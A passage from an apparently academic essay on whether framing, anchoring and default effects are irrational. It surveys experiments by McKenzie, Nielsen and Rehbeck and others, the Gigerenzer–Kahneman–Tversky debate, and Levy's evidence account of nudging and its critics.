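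The third experiment used a slightly modified disease problem. People chose the certain option 71% of the time in the "saved" version and 55% of the time in the "die" version, and about 20% of them showed a framing effect. They rated how reasonable it was to answer the two versions differently on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was 0.4 overall, 1.3 among those who had shown the effect and 0.1 among the rest. This time the argument against description invariance was based on people's aims rather than the speaker's choice of words. A person can reasonably aim either to guarantee some survivors or to keep open the chance of saving everybody, the argument went, and each description may bring out a different aim. Neither this argument nor the one for invariance had much effect on the ratings.

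McKenzie and colleagues note that their results may depend on how they worded the arguments. For the disease problem, they report results only for the 53% of participants who correctly answered a fairly difficult question about the arguments, and the others may have felt differently. They also accept that Slovic and Tversky's principle is itself open to doubt, since researchers who understand these rules well still disagree about them.

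In the second and third experiments, the people who had shown the effect were the ones who found it most reasonable. They may have held that view all along, or they may have been justifying what they had just done. An experiment could separate these explanations by asking some people what they think of the rule before they see any problem.

### Other rules of rational choice

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) explained six rules about choosing between lotteries. Before participants chose any lotteries, they decided whether each rule should choose for them or they should choose for themselves. One rule was transitivity, and another was dominance, which in this setting forbids choosing a lottery when another offers a better chance of winning at least any given amount. A third said that a person who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A when C isn't available. About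 85% of participants wanted each rule, but many then made choices that broke the rules they had wanted. For the 468 such conflicts, the experimenters invited participants to change their lottery choices, drop the rule or leave things as they were.

| Rule | Changed the lotteries to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an unchosen option shouldn't matter | 78% | 2% | 19% |
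| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Dominance | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six rules | 47% | 13% | 37% |

(A few people made changes that still left them inconsistent.)

This supports the error account much more than the beef experiment does, because people who made a change usually sided with the rule. But description invariance wasn't among the six rules. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as one that chooses C over A for anybody who prefers A to B and B to C. Only about 10% of participants wanted these, but those who broke one changed their lotteries to fit it in 20% of cases. Some people evidently go along with whatever rule they are shown. In a separate online experiment, people with lower scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test were more likely to revise their lotteries to fit the rule, so revision isn't always a sign of deeper thought.

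Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) qualify this result in *Reconsidering mistakes*, where they reanalysed the data and repeated part of the experiment with 451 people. They confirmed that people want to follow the rules, but found that participants treated violations as mistakes for only two rules, transitivity and the rule about unchosen options. They suggest that people may not recognise when they have broken the more complicated rules.

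Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, left out the absurd rules, which might have made the standard ones look good by comparison. They also used lotteries that gave people a reason to break the rules. In one pair, both lotteries had a 20% chance of paying €30, but the first had a 42% chance of paying €9 and the second only 38%, so the first is better by the rule of dominance. But a single draw decided both payments, and there was a 20% chance that the first would pay nothing when the second would have paid €30. Someone who dreads regret might prefer the second. Among the violations with a clear interpretation, nearly 70% were intentional, meaning that people kept their choices and rejected the rule. Dominance was the only rule for which intentional violations didn't clearly outnumber mistakes.

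### What agreement can prove about a rule

The ball in the bat-and-ball problem costs 5 cents whether or not participants agree. Someone who insisted on 10 cents after hearing every argument would still be wrong, and so would someone who let the number on a wheel influence her estimate of African countries' share of the United Nations. On questions of fact, a survey of opinions about a rule can show whether people understand it, but not whether it is right.

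Choices between programmes or pension funds are different, because often the only criticism of a person is that she has been inconsistent by her own values. What she thinks on reflection then matters a great deal. If she sees both answers, understands the rule they break and wants to change one, she has made a mistake by her own standards, even if other people could reasonably reject the rule. If she defends both answers, she may still be wrong, because she may have misunderstood or be rationalising. But the critic then has to find something else wrong with her choices, such as that they lose her money, as happened to people who picked the worse of two pairs of gambles.

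People who revise a rating are not always correcting an error in reasoning. Someone who hears only "15% fat" from a knowledgeable friend can reasonably suspect that the beef is fattier than most. Once she sees that the same beef could equally be called "85% lean", and that an experimenter supplied both descriptions, she can no longer infer anything from the wording and should rate the beef the same under both. Her first rating may still have been sensible given what she knew at the time. So the 15% who revised their ratings of the beef don't count clearly against the evidence account.

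That excuse is harder to make for the disease problem, because a person could have worked out most of the second version from the first.

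## What the cases do to the charge of irrationality

People who call framing, anchoring and default effects irrational usually make several claims at once, and a good rational explanation of an effect threatens only some of them. Researchers in the heuristics-and-biases programme, or their readers, have held that:

- people's answers really do shift with wording, defaults and numbers they have just seen;
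- mental shortcuts cause these shifts;
- the shifted answers break a rule that is valid for the question people faced;
- people therefore choose badly in ordinary life.

A rational explanation of these effects doesn't cast doubt on whether they exist, since it assumes that they do. Only better experiments can show that an effect isn't there, as a large replication did for the phone called P97.

Levy's view is compatible with people using shortcuts. "If you know little about the matter, go with the default" is a shortcut, and Levy agrees that people follow cues quickly and mostly without noticing. He disagrees with the error account about whether the shortcut responds to evidence.

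The evidence account mainly undermines the claim that people break a valid rule, and it leaves the rules themselves intact. Sher and McKenzie, for example, use Bayes' rule to defend a customer who thinks "15% fat" beef is fattier than "85% lean" beef. The argument from incomplete preferences is more radical because, if it is right, description invariance does not bind a person whose values leave the choice open.

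Whether people choose badly in everyday life is a separate question. Someone can break a rule of rationality in an experiment and still make good decisions elsewhere. Someone can also end up with a bad pension after reasoning well from misleading evidence.

### Errors in the laboratory, mistakes outside it

In 1987 the psychologist David Funder proposed terms for this difference, and McKenzie and colleagues apply them to framing. Funder uses "error" for a departure from an accepted rule on a task that an experimenter has constructed, and "mistake" for a bad judgement under natural conditions, where something depends on it.

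Visual illusions show how a reasonable method can produce an error. In a drawing by Roger Shepard, two tabletops have the same dimensions on the page, but the left one looks longer and narrower because the drawing suggests that it stretches away from the viewer. Relying on such hints gives the wrong answer for a flat drawing but is the right method with real furniture, since if two tables make equally large images on the eye, the more distant one must be larger. McKenzie and colleagues mention a man who lost his sight at age three and regained it through surgery 40 years later. He doesn't see the illusion, but he has difficulty seeing real objects in three dimensions.

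Kahneman and Tversky also compared framing effects to illusions, to explain why people still want to give both answers after noticing the conflict. Funder argues that an illusion can be a by-product of good eyesight.

But this is only a reason not to assume that every laboratory error comes with a mistake in real life. Some of these effects occur in actual elections and pension plans, not just in the laboratory. It also matters who is harmed. A voter who knows nothing about the candidates loses nothing by marking the first name, but by Ho and Imai's estimates, enough such votes can decide a primary. A judge who let dice add three months to a shoplifter's sentence would harm the shoplifter but be no worse off herself.

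McKenzie and colleagues go further than Funder and argue that typical framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes. Their argument depends on distinguishing coherence (whether a person's answers fit together) from correspondence (whether the answers lead to good results). Researchers rarely know which treatment or savings rate is best for a participant, so they test coherence instead. If exactly one option is best and the participant picks different options under two wordings, at least one choice must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. McKenzie and colleagues call such demonstrations of error "usually illusory", because often no single option is best by the person's own values.

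The argument also applies to two other rules. Procedure invariance requires different ways of asking for a preference to produce the same ranking, and people break it when they choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that adding an option not change how someone ranks the others. People break that rule when a shop that sells two products adds a third that is plainly worse than one of them, and that one then gains customers. In either case, people may have had no settled ranking, or they may have learned something from the change. A shop's range, for instance, is a clue to what other customers buy.

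This defence is weaker where consistency matters for its own sake. If two people commit the same theft in the same circumstances, and one gets five months and the other eight, the second has a complaint even if either sentence would have been acceptable alone. A judge can't justify the difference by saying that the law left her preferences incomplete.

McKenzie and colleagues don't claim that people are perfectly rational. They accept that a framing effect may point to a harmful habit, but think that showing the harm requires knowing people's interests. Researchers sometimes know enough to do this. For example, they can calculate how much an employee loses in matching contributions by staying at a 3% default, without asking whether her choices are consistent. McKenzie and colleagues also suspect that the pattern in the disease problem, caution about gains and boldness about losses, depends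 on exact figures, which people seldom have in ordinary decisions. They may be right, but patients and health officials often do have exact figures.

### Gigerenzer against Kahneman and Tversky

Psychologists had argued over the same claims in the 1990s. Gigerenzer (1991) credited the heuristics-and-biases programme with making judgement under uncertainty a central topic in psychology. But he thought that some of the biases weren't biases, that researchers had taken the correct answers for granted, and that heuristics such as representativeness were too vague to explain anything.

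Much of the argument concerned the conjunction effect. Most people who read a description of Linda, an outspoken woman who cares about social justice, say that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But far fewer people make the mistake when asked how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. Gigerenzer added that, for statisticians who define probability as a frequency in a large class of cases, the probability that one particular woman is a bank teller has no meaning. On their view, people who choose the feminist bank teller in the original question haven't broken any law of probability.

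Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that Gigerenzer had misrepresented their position and ignored evidence that judgements of frequency are also badly biased. Their early question about words with the letter r, for example, asked which words were more common. Kahneman and Tversky also had a good answer on single cases. A particular patient is less likely to die within a week than within a year, and most people would call someone who denied this mistaken rather than say that the question had no meaning.

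In his reply, *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, Gigerenzer (1996) denied having simply claimed that asking about frequencies makes the illusions go away. He said he objected to unnecessarily narrow standards of good reasoning and to heuristics that "explain everything and nothing". Kahneman and Tversky answered once more in a postscript. Gigerenzer (2001) later described the narrow standards as content-blind, because researchers imposed them without looking at what a problem was about or how people understood it.

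Some philosophers think that the two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky* argues that Gigerenzer didn't deny that questions about single cases have right answers, but objected that researchers had assumed, without argument, what those answers were. In 2002 Richard Samuels, Stephen Stich and Michael Bishop reached a similar conclusion about the wider dispute by separating each side's central claims from its rhetoric. One side mainly claimed that people's intuitive judgements break the accepted rules on many problems, and the other that people do well on many problems, especially when these come in a familiar form. Both claims can be true. The two sides contradict each other only when one talks as if people can't reason well and the other as if there are no errors left to explain.

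This seems right about the experiments, but it doesn't settle which rule a given participant should have followed, and there was real disagreement about that. Gigerenzer's arguments also don't all apply equally well to framing and anchoring. His point about frequencies doesn't help much with framing, because the disease problem already describes its certain options by counting people, and the wording still changes what people choose. His complaint about content-blind standards applies much better, since an experimenter who treats "85% lean" and "15% fat" as interchangeable ignores that somebody chose the words. Gigerenzer himself made that argument about framing in 2015, and Levy cites him for it.

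His complaint about vague heuristics also applies to his allies' explanations. "People took it as an implicit recommendation" can be made to fit any result, and so explains nothing, unless it comes with a prediction about when people will stop taking it that way.

### Whether people respond to cues as evidence

Even when a default is excellent evidence that an option is good, a person can accept it for some other reason. In *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, Grundmann illustrates the difference with an imaginary political party whose members refuse to believe that their leader has committed murder, despite overwhelming evidence. The court's press officer releases photographs in which the leader looks ugly and suspicious, and most members come to believe he is guilty. Their belief is true, and they have good evidence for it, but they don't hold it because of that evidence.

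Grundmann thinks Levy overlooks this difference when he writes about defaults. An employee who leaves her savings rate alone because changing it takes too much effort may have good reason to trust her employer, but that is not why she keeps the rate.

Levy thinks people can respond to a reason without recognising it as one. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), he counts a mental process as reasoning if its proper function, or what it is for, is to change a person's confidence or inclinations by as much as the reasons warrant. A failing heart still has the function of pumping blood. So on Levy's view, a voter influenced by the order of names on the ballot is using a reasoning process that works badly on ballots.

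This requires more than good results, but it supports a narrower defence than it may seem to. A smoke alarm has the function of detecting fires. Going off when somebody burns toast doesn't make it a bad alarm, but there is still no fire. Levy therefore has a good answer to people who conclude from biases that the mind is badly made, but a weaker one to an experimenter who says only that a particular answer was wrong.

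It is also hard to tell when a process has misfired without knowing what the process is. Parmer (2022), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, gives the example of a tobacco advertisement that draws attention to the fact that attractive people smoke. This is no reason to buy cigarettes, so Levy would have to say that the process has misfired. But Levy describes such processes mainly as fast, effortless and unconscious, which Parmer compares to describing a mechanism in the brain by the raised heart rate that goes with it. Parmer has some sympathy with Levy's view and doesn't claim to have refuted it, but he argues that nobody can assess it until psychologists know more about how these processes work.

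In *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too*, Douglas proposes a way to tell whether people recognise a recommendation or merely perceive one. Suppose someone takes every receipt on the pavement as a hint to visit the shop that issued it. Even if somebody did once drop a receipt as a hint, she wouldn't have recognised it, because she would have thought the same of any receipt. To recognise recommendations, people must be at least somewhat sensitive to whether anybody is making one.

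Douglas doubts that people in these cases are usually following advice. He cites an experiment at a railway station, in which Kroese and colleagues moved healthy food to a more prominent place. The change worked equally well whether or not they told customers why they had made it, and only 3 of 91 people correctly identified what had influenced them. Douglas argues that if people were following advice, explaining the purpose should have strengthened the effect.

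That isn't conclusive, because customers may already have assumed that the shop wanted them to notice the food. Telling people that nobody chose the arrangement is more informative. Leong told her students that a computer had picked the words describing a basketball player, and they responded to the words anyway, much like the woman with the receipts. But the shoppers in Brown and Krishna's experiments did recognise something, since they responded to a default according to what they thought the seller was up to. Levy's claim about mental processes may therefore be true of only some effects.

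Grundmann lists three kinds of influence that he thinks don't involve reasons. He seems wrong about the first, telling people what most of their peers do, because other people's choices are often evidence of what is worth choosing. He is more convincing about loss frames, which work through loss aversion, because disliking a loss is not evidence of how much the thing is worth. His third example is voting for the politician one likes most when one can't judge who is best. Whether this involves a reason depends on whether likeable politicians tend to be better ones, which a voter is in no position to know.

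### Cues that people should know are worthless

Sullivan-Bissett (2022), in *Believing badly ain't so bad*, a mostly favourable review of Levy's book, agrees with him about the lung specialists. A doctor who learns that another doctor has ordered a scan knows that the other is qualified, which is part of why it is rational to give the order some weight. A voter knows nothing comparable about whoever arranged the names on the ballot. Sullivan-Bissett describes ballot order as a case in which people apply an otherwise rational strategy where it is not appropriate.

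The philosopher Stephen Gadsby raised a more direct challenge in a symposium on the book, and Levy replied in *Response to Commentators*. Gadsby suggested asking what happens when people learn that a default is random. He cited a 1985 experiment by Wegner and colleagues, in which participants heard that feedback on a task had been fixed in advance, regardless of performance. They still gave it weight in judging how well the person had done.

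Levy has little confidence in that experiment, which was small and dates from a period when psychologists did not register their plans in advance. He is sure that such a warning would weaken a cue's influence, but thinks it is an open question whether the influence should fall to zero, because that depends on how much people believe the warning. He also expects people to be discerning when the information matters to them.

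A participant who has just heard an experimenter admit to inventing the feedback has some reason to doubt what the experimenter says next. But, as with the wheel of fortune, this kind of doubt can justify only a limited response.

Some evidence already counts against the prediction that people will be discerning about what matters to them. Dice influenced the legal professionals in Englich's experiments, who were doing something close to their daily work, though nothing real depended on their answers. The evidence is better for Levy's general point that a warning weakens the cue, since the broadest survey of anchoring found that random anchors have less effect or none.

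Levy takes the same approach to the illusory truth effect, the finding that people are more inclined to believe a claim they have heard before. He thinks this looks fairly rational, because a claim that comes from many sources is more likely to be true, and familiarity is a rough sign of how many sources there are. But one advertisement shown ten times also becomes familiar. If people believe it as readily as they would believe ten separate reports, they are relying on a sensible cue but ignoring the number of sources it is supposed to indicate.

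He also replies that careful thinking can produce misleading impressions that are just as persistent. People may flinch at a snake they know is rubber, but they may also find a climate sceptic's argument convincing, and be unable to say what is wrong with it, while knowing that its conclusion is false. Nobody concludes from this that following an argument isn't reasoning. A rational person can have a misleading impression and overrule it.

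That is a good defence of having the impression, but it doesn't cover acting on it. A person who flinches at the rubber snake and then picks it up has overruled her impression, which the lawyers who threw dice didn't do.

### A story that could fit any bias

The evidence account also risks explaining too much. Psychologists can usually find some situation in which a cue is informative, say that people are sensible to follow it there, and call every other case a misfire. Levy writes approvingly of arguments that hindsight bias (thinking afterwards that one could have seen an outcome coming) isn't really a bias, and that confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) is an adaptation for reasoning.

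The evidence account can just as easily be used to defend a plain mistake. Some people would rather draw from a bowl with 9 winning tickets in 100 than from one with 1 in 10. They are told both proportions, and 9% is less than 10%. Yet one could say they are responding to a generally reliable cue, since in ordinary life a larger number of winners often does go with a better chance of winning. If the evidence account excuses this choice, it is hard to see what would count as an error.

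Sullivan-Bissett raises a similar worry about Levy's wider theory that people mostly get things right by relying on others. She wonders whether a critic could offer any case, such as a person who reached the truth by her own efforts while everyone around her was misinformed, that he couldn't redescribe as a success for his view.

The remedy is to predict how a person who treated the cue as evidence would behave and then test that prediction, as experiments with randomly chosen wording and absurdly high anchors have done.

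Levy allows that some mental processes might not be rational, and mentions people's tendency to think better of someone they are preparing to argue for. He has also accepted unwelcome consequences of his view, which suggests that it isn't empty. The philosopher Dan Williams objected that, if Levy is right, white supremacy would be a rational belief for many people in a society whose authorities teach it. Levy agreed. He thinks an ordinary person there might have plenty of higher-order evidence for the ideology and little contact with anyone who could show her that it was false.

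On Levy's account, calling people's reasoning rational does little to excuse its results, because people can reason well from the evidence around them and still arrive at disastrous beliefs. By contrast, Funder warned that people who make errors in the laboratory may make no mistakes in life.

### Nudging as giving reasons

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defined a nudge in 2008 as a way of presenting choices that influences what people do without forbidding any option or significantly changing its price. Critics object that nudges bypass people's reasoning and so fail to respect their autonomy. Thaler and Sunstein reply that some influence is unavoidable. They argue that a cafeteria, for example, has to put some food at eye level and may as well put fruit there.

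Levy rejects both sides' assumption that nudges bypass people's reasoning. If a default is an implicit recommendation, an employer that sets a good savings default gives its staff a good reason to save, much as a financial adviser would. Refusing to nudge may even show less respect for people, because it leaves them with worse evidence. But Levy compares a bad default to a lie, which misleads people by giving them false information to reason from.

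The philosopher Victor Kumar distinguishes nudges, which exploit simple heuristics, from what he calls bumps, which engage the flexible learning people do without noticing. Levy accepts that the processes differ but sees no moral difference. He thinks careful deliberation also consists of many inflexible processes working together, and that several of them are at work when somebody responds to a default.

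Andreas Schmidt, in a 2019 defence of nudging that Douglas describes, uses a less demanding idea of rationality. Schmidt counts a way of deciding as rational in a particular environment if, given the person's psychology, it reliably helps her achieve her ends there. On this view, a government can make people more rational by changing the environment to suit their habits. If prisoners tend to pick whatever food is at eye level, and most of them want to live to see their grandchildren, putting healthy food there makes their habit more rational.

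Douglas argues that these defences may prove too much. He imagines prison staff who want prisoners to drink more water and spray the cafeteria with a hormone that makes them thirsty. Thirst usually serves people's ends, and with the spray it serves them better, so the spray appears acceptable on Schmidt's argument. It may also be acceptable on Levy's if it affects prisoners more the more dehydrated they are, because their response then closely follows their actual reasons to drink. Yet spraying people with a hormone doesn't seem to treat them as rational agents.

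Levy could reply that giving someone a reason means communicating with her, and that a spray communicates nothing. An employer's default would then still count as giving a reason where employees take it as advice. But the reply would exclude many of the nudges Levy wants to defend, because people who don't notice that anyone has arranged the food aren't receiving a message either.

According to Parmer, a person influenced by a nudge can still reason well, provided that the rule of thumb it triggers suits the situation and she can drop that rule when she sees a better way to decide. The rule "if you don't know enough to choose, do nothing" is good when an expert has set the default but bad when a salesman has. He advises designers to use rules that draw on people's own view of what matters, such as "take the first satisfactory meal" rather than "take the first meal", because the person then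 decides what counts as satisfactory.

Levy has also defended what he calls nudges to reason, which aim to make people more receptive to evidence. Grundmann gives the example of Fox News reporting that the stories that Barack Obama was born abroad were invented. Viewers should take this seriously, because a channel that speaks against its own side probably has strong evidence. *Autonomy, nudging and post-truth politics* (Keeling 2018) replies that Levy hasn't shown that such nudges respect people's autonomy. One difficulty is that whoever arranges such a report has picked the speaker for the effect on the audience. If the channel ran the correction as a favour, it wasn't speaking against its own interest, and viewers who knew about the arrangement would give the report less weight.

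The better the evidence account is, the more useful its findings are to people who want to exploit others. Parmer describes a serious threat that he thinks has received too little attention. If people reason while a nudge influences them, a designer can use their good reasoning to lead them to the choice the designer wants.

Suppose three-quarters of the people who set defaults pick the better option 70% of the time, and the rest serve their own interests and pick it only 30% of the time. A default then points to the better option 60% of the time. If half of the setters serve their own interests, the figure is 50%, and a default is no evidence of which option is better. People who still trust defaults as if every setter were honest will follow bad ones whenever they are less than 70% sure of the alternative, so those who know least are the most likely to be misled.

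Setting a misleading default is also safer for a seller than lying. A seller whose website ticks the travel insurance box in advance hasn't said that the insurance is worth buying, so a customer who pays for it can't point to a false statement. Disclosure alone may not protect her, because the railway station experiment suggests that explaining the purpose of a nudge may not weaken it.

Stating the recommendation openly might do more. An employer that had to print "we recommend that you save 3%" beside the default would have to defend a rate that costs employees part of their matching contributions.
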